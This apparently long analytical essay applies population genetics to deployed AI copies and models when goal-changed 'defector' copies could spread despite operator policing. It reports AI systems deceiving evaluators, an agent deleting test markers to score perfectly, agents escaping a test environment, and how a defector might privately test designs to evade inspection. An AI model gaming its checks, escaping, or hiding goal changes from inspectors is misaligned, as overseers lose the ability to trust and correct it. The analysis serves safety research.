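If each new copy's source is chosen at random, the variance in the number of successors per copy (σ²) is about 1, and the effective population size (Ne) is about the number of copies (N). If every copy leaves exactly one successor, σ² is zero and there is no drift, so a variant in one copy stays in one copy. Ne can therefore be larger than N. More often, a few parents produce most of the offspring, which lowers Ne. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* gives an example in which one of ten parents has 50 offspring, another has 25 and the other eight have none, so Ne is 1.8.

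Selection also makes reproductive success more unequal, which reduces the effective population size. According to *Seasonal fluctuations in fitness result in severe reductions in effective population size*, the reduction is severe when selection keeps changing direction. Operators might cause a similar reduction if they copied the best coding agents one month and the most polite ones the next.

### Past bottlenecks

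Drift removes about 1/N of a population's variation per round, so the smallest rounds matter most. As *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* explains, the right average is the harmonic mean, which averages 1/N instead of N:

**Ne = t/(1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/N_t)**

Deffner and colleagues describe a population of 1,000 that fell to 10 individuals ten generations ago. Over those ten generations, its Ne is 10/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 92, although its ordinary average size is 901. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* simulates virus populations that repeatedly grow from 23 to a million in 13 generations, with an Ne of only 176. If the reference population shrank to three copies on one day a year, its Ne would be roughly 1,000, and adding copies during the rest of the year would hardly change that.

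This low figure describes drift over many years. *Robust Estimation of Recent Effective Population Size* points out that a variant spreading now is affected by a population size closer to the current head count.

### Lewontin's paradox and genetic draft

Without selection, genetic diversity should rise in proportion to effective population size (Ne). Lewontin noticed in 1974 that abundant species are much less diverse than their numbers suggest. Buffalo (2021), in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, compared 172 groups of animals and found that diversity varies by a factor of about 100, while population sizes vary by far more. The fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* has a population above 10^14. According to *Previously unmeasured genetic diversity explains part of Lewontin's paradox*, two of its DNA sequences differ at about 1% of positions, though theory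 predicts more than 10%. For humans, Deffner and colleagues cite an Ne of around 10,000, which is less than one for every 700,000 people alive.

Biologists still disagree about the cause. *Half a Century of Controversy* lists repeated bottlenecks and lower mutation rates in large populations among the possible explanations. Another is *hitchhiking*, in which a beneficial mutation spreads and the genes next to it on the chromosome spread too, replacing other versions of those genes. *Molecular Population Genetics* describes the work of John Gillespie, who called the resulting random changes *genetic draft*. A neutral gene can spread to the whole population because it happened to be near a beneficial mutation when that mutation began to spread.

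*Natural Selection Constrains Neutral Diversity across A Wide Range of Species* argues that selection limits diversity, but Buffalo concludes that the effect, as currently modeled, is too weak to explain the paradox. This is partly because animals recombine their genes, so each sweep removes variation from only a stretch of chromosome. *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* notes that in organisms that do not recombine, such as bacteria, a sweep can remove variation from an entire chromosome. Operators copy a file of weights whole, which makes it more like a bacterial chromosome, so draft should affect AI copies more than it affects flies.

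If k sweeps occur per round, any two copies probably share an ancestor within about 1/k rounds, so Ne for neutral changes is at most about 1/k, however large N is. With one sweep per century and daily rounds, the limit is about 36,500. This limit is rough. In the simulations of *Population genetic processes affecting the mode of selective sweeps*, influenza kept far more diversity than this theory predicts, probably in part because several beneficial variants often swept together.

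Draft can also spread defectors that policing would otherwise contain. Suppose that once a century an improvement that doesn't affect goals appears in a random copy, makes it multiply 10% faster and sweeps the reference population. If that copy is a defector, its goal spreads with the improvement. With μ = 10^-12 and a 1% disadvantage for defectors, one copy in 10^10 is a defector. There would be 10^10 sweeps in a trillion years, so we would expect about one to start in a defector. With a disadvantage of one in a million, we would expect about 360.

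Without sweeps, takeover was practically impossible in both cases. These sweeps would stop if the population stopped improving, and 10% improvements are unlikely to keep arriving for a trillion years. Operators could also inspect any unusually successful lineage before letting it spread.

### Star copying and chain copying

In *star copying*, operators make every copy directly from one of a few stored files. In *chain copying*, they make each new copy from a running copy from the previous round, so it inherits any changes in that copy.

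Suppose operators refresh 10^9 copies every day from three files. Deffner and colleagues analyze the equivalent case in human culture, where a whole generation learns from only R people. The variance in the number of successors is (N − 1)/R, here about 3.3 × 10^8, and the effective population size, Ne, equals R, here 3. In their model, the role models change every generation, whereas stored files can stay the same for years. During that time, a change in a running copy's weights is not passed on to later copies. Weights can therefore evolve only among the three files, where a generation is the time between replacements of a file.

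The same billion copies can have a much larger Ne for their notes than for their weights. Suppose each new copy also receives the notes of one randomly chosen copy from the day before. For notes, σ² is then about 1 and Ne is about 10^9. Selection outweighs drift when s is larger than about 1/(2Ne), which is 17% for the weights but one in two billion for the notes. A slightly advantageous instruction could therefore spread through the notes while the weights stayed the same.

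The effective population size (Ne) for notes is close to the number of copies only if many copies' notes are read about equally often. Deffner and colleagues find that Ne drops substantially in networks where a few well-connected individuals have most of the influence. If most copies read the notes of the same few popular agents, those agents have the same role as the stored files.

### Copying depth

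Chain copying has a second disadvantage, because errors accumulate along the line. If each copying has a chance μ of introducing a defecting change, g copyings in a row all avoid one with probability (1 − μ)^g. The chance of at least one change is therefore

**1 − (1 − μ)^g**

The number g is the *copying depth*, the number of copyings between the original file and a given copy. At μ = 10^-12 with daily copying, and leaving selection aside, the chances are:

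| Copy | Depth g | Chance of a defecting change |
|---|---|---|
| Star, on any day | 1 | 10^-12 |
| Chain, after a year | 365 | 3.65 × 10^-10 |
| Chain, after a million years | 3.65 × 10^8 | 0.04% |
| Chain, after a billion years | 3.65 × 10^11 | 31% |
| Chain, after a trillion years | 3.65 × 10^14 | practically 100% |

A star stays at depth one because each day's copies start again from the file, so errors disappear along with the previous day's copies. In the earlier balance, this is policing with |s| = 1, so the average number of defectors at any time is Nμ and no defecting lineage lasts more than one round. Distributing the file through regional servers adds a step or two to the depth, which still does not grow with time.

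The stored file, however, would have to be recopied as its storage medium wore out. If the medium lasted ten years, a trillion years would require 10^11 replacements, and at the same μ the chance of a defecting change in the file would be about 10%. Operators would have to check these replacements much more carefully than the daily copying. This would be feasible because three files would need only 3 × 10^11 copy operations in all, compared with 3.65 × 10^23 for the running copies.

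### Why a small Ne has two effects

With three files, a heritable change in the weights can start in only three places instead of a billion. But once it is in one of them, a third of the population has it by the next day, or the whole population if there is only one file.

Selection among the files is also too weak to remove the change. Suppose that operators replace each worn-out file with a copy of one of the three, and slightly favor the files whose copies do best. Kimura's formula gives these chances that a change in one file, or in one copy of a chain-copied population, eventually takes over:

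| Net advantage s | Chain, 10^9 copies | Star, three files |
|---|---|---|
| +1% | 2% | 34.0% |
| 0 | 10^-9 | 33.3% |
| −1% | practically zero | 32.7% |

A changed file with a 10% disadvantage still has a 27% chance of taking over, so the makers cannot rely on competition to keep the original goal.

They can rely on comparison instead, since three files are few enough to check bit by bit and repair by majority vote. Without such a check, one corrupted file could be enough to overwhelm policing, because it would make up one third of the population, the tipping point in the earlier example where policing weakened as defectors spread.

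### Today's models and their releases

Current deployment is close to a star. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI providers worldwide process about 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) per second. If one token in nine is output, as Epoch AI assumes for Google, and models write at 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed in Epoch AI's calculation, they would be writing about 16 million responses at any moment. The true number could be several times higher or lower. Traffic is growing quickly. Use of Google's models through its programming interface rose 40% in three months, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

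Other estimates measure how much work the models could do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts OpenAI's capacity in October 2025 at about 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a similar total, 6.8 million, but for the whole world, so the two estimates differ more than their totals suggest.

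Many of these millions of copies share the same set of weights in memory. Epoch AI calculates that, for short requests, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs reaches full efficiency with about 870 users, who all share one 500-gigabyte set. An undetected memory fault in that set could affect all of their conversations until the operator reloaded the weights.

All these copies come from very few master files. *Anthropic models*, a third-party list from about September 2026, shows four active and nine legacy Claude models. If each has one master file, the effective population size (Ne) for changes to Claude's weights is at most about 13, and lower if most of the traffic goes to a few models.

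A new release works like an extreme bottleneck. On February 13, 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, as it had announced two weeks earlier (OpenAI, 2026). Any accidental changes in the weights of the copies running there disappeared with them. The reset was incomplete, because the four older models among them remained available to developers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also describes a commitment to preserve the weights of retired models, so a retired model could in principle be copied again.

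Regular resets leave little time for a variant to spread. If operators restored the whole reference population from a trusted file once a year, a variant that began in one copy would need an advantage of nearly 8% per daily round to reach half the population before the next reset. Real releases give less protection because they install a newly trained model instead of restoring a trusted file. The new model's goals may differ from the old one's, and any difference would be present in every copy from the first day.

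GPT-4o's history also shows that files can compete. OpenAI first withdrew the model in August 2025 and restored it after users objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its style as people-pleasing and says some users had become attached to it. If the style caused the attachment, it helped keep the file in use for six more months, though the makers had not chosen it for that purpose. By the end, only 0.1% of users selected the model on any given day.

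A new model release does not reset everything that a copy inherits. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that earlier conversations can carry over to newer models, including what users have shared about their goals and preferences. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, move automatically to the closest new model. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), so a handful of weight files may be used with hundreds of millions of separate histories. A harmful instruction in one history can outlast many models, but it cannot spread to other users' copies as long as each history stays with one user. It could spread if agents began passing their notes to one another.

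## How large is a defector's advantage after policing?

A harmful instruction that agents pass on in their notes becomes common only if its carriers gain more in growth than they lose to policing. Let g be a defector's growth advantage before policing, and let c be the chance per round that other copies find a defector and remove or repair it. A defector then leaves (1 + g)(1 − c) defectors on average, so its net advantage is

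**s = (1 + g)(1 − c) − 1 ≈ g − c**

The approximation holds when g and c are small. Policing makes s negative if c is greater than g/(1 + g), which gives these break-even points for daily rounds:

| Growth advantage g | Policing must catch more than | Average time before capture at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0001% a day | 2,700 years |
| 1% | 0.99% a day | 101 days |
| 10% | 9.1% a day | 11 days |
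| 100% | 50% a day | 2 days |
| 900% | 90% a day | 27 hours |

Slow policing is enough against defectors that copy themselves slowly, but there is almost no time to stop one that makes ten copies a day. Kimura's formula shows that in a population of a trillion, the sign of s, the defector's advantage after policing, matters much more than its size.

Policing reduces defectors' advantage only if it removes a larger fraction of defectors than of ordinary copies. If it wrongly removes a fraction e of ordinary copies, the net advantage is about g − c + e. Removing 1% of all copies at random leaves the advantage unchanged, because c and e are equal.

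Defectors will grow at different rates, and policing has to outweigh the growth of the fastest. Suppose one defector arises a day (μ = 10^-12) and growth advantages follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1%. If policing catches 10% a day, the average defector has an s of −9%. But about one in 67,000 has a positive s, and roughly 100 million lineages would succeed over a trillion years. Catching 23% a day would reduce that number to about 0.6. This large improvement depends on very fast defectors being extremely rare, which may not be true if defectors can redesign themselves.

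### Where a growth advantage could come from

Ordinary copies spend resources on the shared goal, and a defector could spend them on copying instead. If ordinary copies devote a share w of their resources to the goal and the rest to copying, a defector that only copies has an advantage of g = w/(1 − w). That is about 1% if the goal takes 1% of resources and 900% if it takes 90%. A defector can also gain by skipping checks. If checks take up 5% of the time needed to make a copy, a defector that omits them copies about 5% faster.

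Both estimates assume that copies control their own resources. In the reference population all the hardware is in use, so a new copy has to take another's place. If a scheduler fills places at random, extra effort at copying achieves nothing and g is close to zero. If it fills them according to test scores or user ratings, g depends on what raises those scores or ratings.

Ordinary copies can also choose to expand, and Carl Shulman has argued that pursuing their values may slow their growth only slightly. Copies that want something other than more copies still have a reason to multiply, because a larger population can do more for their goal later. They could put 99% of their resources into growth while rivals threaten them, which would leave a defector an advantage of only about 1%.

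This argument is strongest while there is unused hardware or territory. In a population that has had no room to grow for a billion years, postponing the goal any longer would amount to giving it up. Ordinary copies could instead work on the goal in normal times and switch to copying when defectors become noticeable. Unlike policing, this would not require identifying the defectors. But matching the defectors' growth only keeps their share constant, so policing would still have to reduce it.

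### Is AI domesticated or feral?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior and may become a dominant force in AI development. "Selfish" here means that an AI spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it does better whenever an undetected violation would benefit it, which raises g. Competition between companies or armies lowers c by encouraging them to cut human checks, which cost money and look unnecessary after months without an error.

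Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent this competition. A unified population would have that coordination from the start, so the argument about rival companies does not apply to it, but the argument about weaker rules does, because a copy could also gain by breaking a rule unnoticed. Hendrycks also expects AI agents to vary because specialists and mixed groups outperform uniform ones. A unified population might benefit from that variety too, but it could vary its copies' skills without varying their goal.

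In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in the journal PNAS that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" settings, where humans control which systems reproduce, from open "ecosystem" settings. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which took part in the work, says that even breeders may erode their own control, because they will probably select for cognitive ability.

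The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July that AI is domesticated and that the authors overstate how close the danger is. In biology, according to Human Progress, an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. Dogs rarely attack people because breeders kill aggressive dogs or do not let them breed. In our terms, a breeder chooses which traits raise g and can make c close to 1 for any trait they notice.

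Boudry and Simon Friederich had already argued against Hendrycks, in *The Selfish Machine*, that selection by agents with foresight need not favor selfish traits. They agree with him that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. In another essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry likewise welcomes the attention to evolution but thinks that scenario is further away than the PNAS paper suggests.

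Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behavior, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to reproduce. Some AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instruction, and some have done so by exploiting security flaws. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but think the possible harm is too great to wait for more evidence.

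Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also selected for visible traits for millennia without understanding genetics. Boudry also argues that language models don't deceive in their own interest, because how well a deployed model deceives people has no effect on its future propagation.

That last claim is too strong. The six-month delay in retiring GPT-4o showed that a model's effect on people can influence how long its file survives. Price's equation applies whether or not the model has an interest in the outcome.

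Boudry's argument is better as a reason to expect few defectors at first. If AI systems have no built-in drive to preserve themselves, selection would have to create one, which Boudry thinks could take millions of rounds. That is reassuring about the next few years, but at one round a day, a million rounds would take only about 2,700 years. Selection may also be unnecessary. A commenter on Boudry's essay points to agents built on OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to complete their task.

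The two sides disagree less about what to do. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and expects that domesticated AIs will have to hunt down feral ones, which is a form of policing. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators first need a reproducible way to tell when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to require controls. They would assess both the model and the system around it. For a population of copies, this assessment would have to estimate μ, g and c.

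### When the test rewards deception

A breeder can select only for what the breeder measures, so a defector that looks good may do well. Harris models this with humans deciding how much computing power each AI's descendants receive. An AI's fitness is the sum of a part that comes from real ability and a part that comes from deceiving evaluators, and AIs pass on the two parts independently. With bounded fitness and locked copies, as before, the population approaches maximum ability and maximum deception.

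For example, if ability earns 100 units of computing power and deception earns one more, a deceptive AI has a 1% advantage over an equally able honest one. If inspections take more than one unit from deceptive AIs on average, honest AIs are fitter and, by the same theorem, favored. Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on objective tasks. This would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, although AIs might still exploit flaws in the tasks.

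Harris measures a lineage's long-run success by the geometric mean of its growth, which matters when policing comes in bursts. Suppose a defecting lineage grows by 10% a day, but a search every tenth day removes 70% of it. Over ten days, the lineage is multiplied by 1.1^10 × 0.3, or about 0.78, so it shrinks by about 2.5% a day, even though the ordinary average of its daily growth factors is above 1, at 1.023.

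Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated selection by an imperfect test. Each model holds a set of beliefs. A belief has a true value, which may be good or bad for the world, and an alignment signal, which raises or lowers the model's test score. A deceptive belief has a bad value but a good signal. If value and signal have a correlation of ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

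1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This is 25% with no correlation and about 10% with a correlation of 0.8. Models with higher scores then leave more copies.

When copies inherited their beliefs unchanged, selection could act only on the models present at the start, so drift and starting conditions largely decided the result. The test favored beliefs with good signals regardless of their actual value, so deceptive beliefs ended at 35% on average when signal and value were uncorrelated, and disappeared when the correlation was perfect. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but hardly changed the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21%.

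Mutation introduced random beliefs, which gave selection more variation to act on. Under the strongest selection, the average test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. But the models' average true value to the world was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058). Because that difference is small, the simulation is better evidence that scores can rise without real improvement than that selection makes models much more harmful.

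Eicher also tried several remedies. Improving the evaluator's ability to detect bad values reduced deception but lowered test scores. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value on its own. Combining both remedies with mutation reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about nine percentage points and raised true value, while test scores stayed about the same.

### Language models in a simulated market

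*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports selection among real language models. Each run had 20 agents and 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Every round they answered an arithmetic problem, and each agent earned 100 units of currency whether its answer was right or wrong.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors were free but each output token cost one unit. Agents started with 1,000 units, and those that went bankrupt disappeared. A rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents filled each gap. The researchers never told the agents about these rules. In a control condition, they removed two agents at random each round. They ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

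| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The rise in accuracy under random removal was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the rewriting step itself favors more careful prompts.

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nothing in it rewarded wrong answers. Agents that write out their reasoning are more accurate but use more tokens, so selecting for lower token use also lowered accuracy.

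We can use these results to estimate how much policing would have been needed to protect accuracy. At the end, agents in the token market used 283 fewer tokens per answer than agents in the accuracy market, but their error rate was 84 percentage points higher. If both kinds of agent competed in a market that charged for tokens, short answers would pay better unless the average penalty for an error exceeded 283/0.84, or about 337 units. With a fine of 500 units for each error caught, somebody would have to check about two answers in three to reach that average.

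### How large are the measured values of s?

Pilgrim and colleagues do not report s, but they traced which agents descended from which founder. In the token market, the leading founder's lineage grew from 5% of the population to an average of 93%. Relative to all other lineages combined, it grew about 250-fold in 25 rounds, or about 25% per round. Some of this growth was luck, since one lineage always ends up ahead. When agents were removed at random, the leading lineage still reached 32%, a ninefold increase relative to the others. Dividing the 250-fold increase by this ninefold increase leaves growth of about 14% per round.

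About two of the 20 agents went bankrupt each round, so a full copying round lasted about ten market rounds. Over that time, the leading lineage would leave very roughly four to nine times as many copies as its rivals, which is an s of 300% to 800%. The rules made selection unusually harsh. At 309 tokens per answer, the average founder lost 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

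It is also an estimate of g, because nobody policed the inaccurate agents. The estimate would carry over to a unified population only if that population used a similar rule to choose which copies to multiply. Eicher's simulations do not provide a measured value either, because the strength of selection, β, is an input. A model whose score is higher by ΔF leaves e^(βΔF) times as many copies. At β = 15, a score difference of 0.1 gives an advantage of about 350%.

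None of these studies measures how a defector fares against copies that look for it, so we don't know whether s is positive or negative in a self-policing population. The sign may also depend on the model. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents played a donation game and the top half survived each generation. Cooperation increased over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased with GPT-4o.

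### Does it matter that AI systems change by design?

One objection is that Darwinian results do not apply to AI systems, because most changes to them are deliberate. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares blind and directed change in a single model. In each generation, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds. A lineage grows fastest when the share of its members choosing each action equals that action's chance of success.

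In the main example, the best share suddenly rises from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way, and its lineage has a growth advantage of about 8% per generation. This advantage follows from the numbers chosen for the example and is not a measurement. Lo and Zhao then calculate how long the population takes to recover 99% of the growth it has lost:

| Type of evolution | How the other individuals change | Generations needed |
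|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | They do not change, so the adapted lineage has to replace them | 145 |
| Lamarckian | They close 10% of the gap per generation and pass on what they learn | 22 |
| Agent-directed | They also try a random variant that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |

With ten variants per generation instead of one, agent-directed evolution takes 3.9 generations.

The difference grows when the new behavior starts out rarer. If one copy in a trillion has adapted, selection would need about 340 generations to make the behavior common, while Lamarckian learning would still need about 22. A single new variant is unlikely to spread, but that offers no protection if copies learn a defecting goal from shared experience, because the whole population can shift at once. This shift appears in the second term of Price's equation.

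Directed change can also go in the wrong direction. When Lo and Zhao gave the learners an evaluator with the wrong target, the learners approached it as quickly as they had the right one, and trying more variants only got them there sooner. If the evaluator's target were 55% instead of 60%, the correctly adapted lineage would keep an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation and would need about 1,800 generations to outgrow the others. Even this slow correction requires selection to favor the right behavior, and among AI copies, selection might instead favor fast copying and make the error worse.

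Deliberate design can also help a defector get past policing. Lo and Zhao cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code. One agent was supposed to stop hallucinating tool use, but it got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect the problem. If one design in 1,000 would escape inspection, a blind mutation has a 0.1% chance of producing such a design. A defector that can privately test 1,000 random designs against a copy of the inspection has a 63% chance of finding one.

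Copies with the shared goal can use design too. They have a reason to give their successors the same goal, because successors with a different one would not pursue it. They can also repair defectors instead of waiting for ordinary copies to outgrow them. In Lo and Zhao's model, learning outpaces selection if it closes more than 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap per generation, where Δ is the adapted lineage's advantage in logarithmic growth. This has the same form as the break-even point for policing, with e^Δ in place of 1 + g. If defectors had the advantage used in Lo and Zhao's example, the threshold would be 7.8%, so repairing 10% of them per round would make them decline.

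Repair works only if the inspectors can recognize a changed goal. They could search for designs that escape their inspection and fix the weaknesses they find. They could also limit how much computing power any copy can use in private. If that limit allows a defector only ten private trials, its chance of finding a design that escapes inspection falls from 63% to 1%.

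## What if defection needs several changes?

The estimates so far assume that a single change turns an ordinary copy into a successful defector, but it may take two. Inspectors might catch any copy whose goal has changed, unless a second change hides the first. The second change would be useless by itself, because an ordinary copy has nothing to hide, so only a copy with both changes would spread.

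Biologists say such a variant lies across a *fitness valley* if the first change alone reduces fitness, or across a *plateau* if it makes no difference. Retinoblastoma, a cancer of the eye, involves a plateau. According to *Cancer initiation with epistatic interactions between driver and passenger mutations* (2013), the first hit to a tumor-suppressing gene is neutral for the cell, and the second gives the cell a large advantage.

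A population can acquire both changes in two ways. Chance can spread the first change to every copy before the second appears. Or the second change can arise in a small lineage that carries the first, before that lineage has spread or died out. Natalia Komarova and colleagues named this second way *stochastic tunneling* in *Mutation-selection networks of cancer initiation* (2003), which models the early stages of cancer in small groups of cells.

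### How often a first step leads to a second

In this section, μ is the probability that a copy acquires a particular change in a given round. A copy with only the first change leaves 1 − δ copies on average, where δ is the disadvantage of that change. A copy with both changes has a net advantage of s, and its lineage lasts with probability 2s, as before.

Let p be the chance that a lineage starting from one first-step copy eventually produces a lasting defector. Proulx (2011), in *The rate of multi-step evolution in Moran and Wright-Fisher populations*, calculates p from the ways the lineage can fail. The founding copy must not produce a lasting defector itself, and the lineages of all its successors must fail too:

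1 − p = (1 − 2μs)·e^(−(1−δ)p)

Taking logarithms and keeping only the largest terms gives p²/2 + δp = 2μs, so

**p = √(δ² + 4μs) − δ**

New first steps appear Nμ times per round, which gives two simple rates:

- If δ is far below 2√(μs), the first step is effectively neutral and successful defectors arise at a rate of **2Nμ√(μs)** per round.
- If δ is far above 2√(μs), the rate is **2Nμ²s/δ**.

Many papers give half these values. Proulx shows that this is because they use the Moran model, in which chance has a stronger effect than in the model used here.

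In the policed case, with δ = 0.01, the copies in a first-step lineage run for an average of 100 days in total, and on each of those days the lineage produces a lasting defector with probability 2μs.

The square root in the neutral case comes from the few lineages that happen to last a long time. A neutral lineage has a chance of about 2/t of lasting t rounds, and the survivors average t/2 copies. A lineage that lasts ten times as long is ten times as rare, but it has about 100 times as many opportunities for the second change. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) shows that most successes come from lineages that last about 1/√(μs) rounds and reach about 1/√(μs) copies.

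### One, two and three changes compared

Suppose that μ is 10^-15 for each change and s is 10^-6. Over a trillion years, the reference population would have these results:

| Changes needed | Expected takeovers | μ at which one takeover is expected |
|---|---|---|
| One | 730,000 | 1.4 × 10^-21 |
| Two, with a neutral first step | 23 | 1.2 × 10^-16 |
| Two, with a first step policed at δ = 0.01 | 7.3 × 10^-8 | 3.7 × 10^-12 |
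| Three, with two neutral steps | 0.3 | about 2 × 10^-15 |
| Three, with both early steps policed at δ = 0.01 | 7.3 × 10^-21 | 5.2 × 10^-9 |

A neutral first step makes takeover about 32,000 times rarer than in the one-change case, far less than the factor of 10^15 one might expect from the inverse of the second mutation rate. Policing the first step makes takeover a further 300 million times rarer.

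The neutral formula holds only for populations well above 1/(2√(μs)), or 16 billion copies. In a smaller population, the first change usually spreads to every copy by chance before the second arises. A neutral change spreads this way at a rate of μ per round whatever the population's size, so a billion copies could expect about 0.37 takeovers in a trillion years instead of 23.

The formula also holds only when Nμ is well below 1. *Evolution of resistance and progression to disease during clonal expansion of cancer* states the same two limits in a theorem about when the first cell with both mutations appears. If Nμ is large, new first-step lineages arise constantly and the formula underestimates the wait. At μ = 10^-10, it gives 1,370 years for the first success, while Weissman and colleagues' method for large populations gives about 24,000. They tested their formulas with 500 simulations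 for each set of values and found excellent agreement except near Nμ = 1, where the predictions were accurate only to about 30%.

The policed formula covers a wider range of population sizes. At δ = 0.01 it works for populations well above about 2,000 copies, even when Nμ is large. With only three stored files, though, policing at δ = 0.01 would not stop a first step from spreading.

For three changes, the same calculation applies twice. If both early steps are neutral, a first-step lineage has about a 3.6 × 10^-13 chance of tunneling all the way, which is less than its 10^-12 chance of spreading to every copy. In a typical takeover, then, the first change spreads to every copy, and the population tunnels through the other two. If operators police both early steps, each step multiplies the expected number of takeovers by μ/δ, or 10^-13. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) finds a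 similar pattern for valleys of any length, where the crossing rate depends on the mutation rate raised to the power of the number of steps.

These figures are for one path to defection, and there may be many. Weissman and colleagues point out that two-change adaptations could arise before one-change adaptations simply because there are so many more pairs of changes. In our example, this would happen if two-change paths to defection outnumbered one-change paths by more than 32,000 to one. That is quite possible, because a trillion-parameter file has about eight trillion times as many pairs of bits as single bits. Most of the risk would then remain even if an audit found no dangerous single flips.

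Ochs and Desai (2015) find in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* that, when a simple improvement is also available, the chance of crossing a fitness valley rises with population size over some ranges and falls over others.

### Is it better to catch first steps or finished defectors?

Suppose that finished defectors grow 10% faster than ordinary copies before policing, and that the first of two changes is neutral. With no policing, the reference population would expect about 6,800 takeovers in a trillion years. If operators could catch 1% of one kind of copy per day, their choice would matter a great deal:

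| What operators catch | Expected takeovers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,800 |
| 1% of finished defectors a day | 6,500 |
| 1% of first-step copies a day | 0.006 |

Catching 1% of finished defectors a day is far below the 9.1% needed to outweigh their growth. Catching copies that have only the first change helps even when it is slow, because those copies have no growth advantage to overcome.

Very slow policing would be enough in the earlier example with s = 10^-6. If operators removed only one in a million first-step copies a day, the expected number of takeovers would fall from 23 to 0.0007. Operators also have plenty of time to act, because in a successful neutral lineage the second change arises on average 60 million years after the first. By then, billions of copies may already carry the first change.

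Even if every copy with only the first change were removed, a small risk would remain, because both changes could happen in the same round. If the changes are independent, the expected number of takeovers in a trillion years would be about 7 × 10^-10.

### What the checks have to cover

A first step toward defection may not affect behavior, and if it doesn't, watching what copies do will not reveal it. Comparing a copy's weights with a trusted file would reveal any change, harmful or not. Notes and memories are harder to check because they are supposed to change. An operator who deleted every unfamiliar sentence would also delete what the copies had learned, so first steps are more likely to persist in notes than in weights.

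The checks also need to cover every possible first step. If changes A and B can occur in either order and both are neutral alone, there are two paths and about 46 expected takeovers. Policing only A leaves 23, because a copy can still acquire B first. If any of 10,000 second changes could complete the defection, a neutral first step would lead to 100 times as many takeovers and a policed one to 10,000 times as many. The policed path would still be far safer, with 0.0007 expected takeovers instead of 2,300.

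A permanent gap in coverage is much worse than a temporary one. Suppose a tenth of the reference population has no checks for first steps, and copies in that tenth are always made from one another. First steps can drift freely there, so we would expect about 2.3 takeovers in a trillion years, even if operators remove 1% of first-step copies a day everywhere else. If the whole population instead went without these checks for one year in every ten, the expected number would rise by only about 28%, from 7.3 × 10^-8 to 9.4 × 10^-8. The increase is small because few first-step copies arise in a year, and operators remove most of their descendants once the checks resume.

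Biologists have found a similar effect in organisms with identical genes but different fitness. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* simulated such differences and found that they sped up valley crossing if they lasted several generations, because they weakened selection against the intermediate stage. For AI copies, the equivalent would be a lineage that stays in a poorly monitored data center for many rounds.

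### Evidence from viruses and digital organisms

Valley crossing also happens outside mathematical models. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* says that pairs of mutations in which the first is harmful on its own occur in cancers and microbes and have driven pandemic waves. Weissman and colleagues cite citrate use in *E. coli* as a trait that may have needed several mutations to evolve, and an influenza study in which adaptations that needed two mutations seem to have arisen faster than those that needed one.

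Following every mutation in a living population is difficult, so some of the clearest evidence comes from self-replicating computer programs. Art Covert and colleagues let 50 populations of these programs evolve for 45,000 generations each. They then traced the lineage of the most successful program in each population and tested what would have happened without each harmful mutation.

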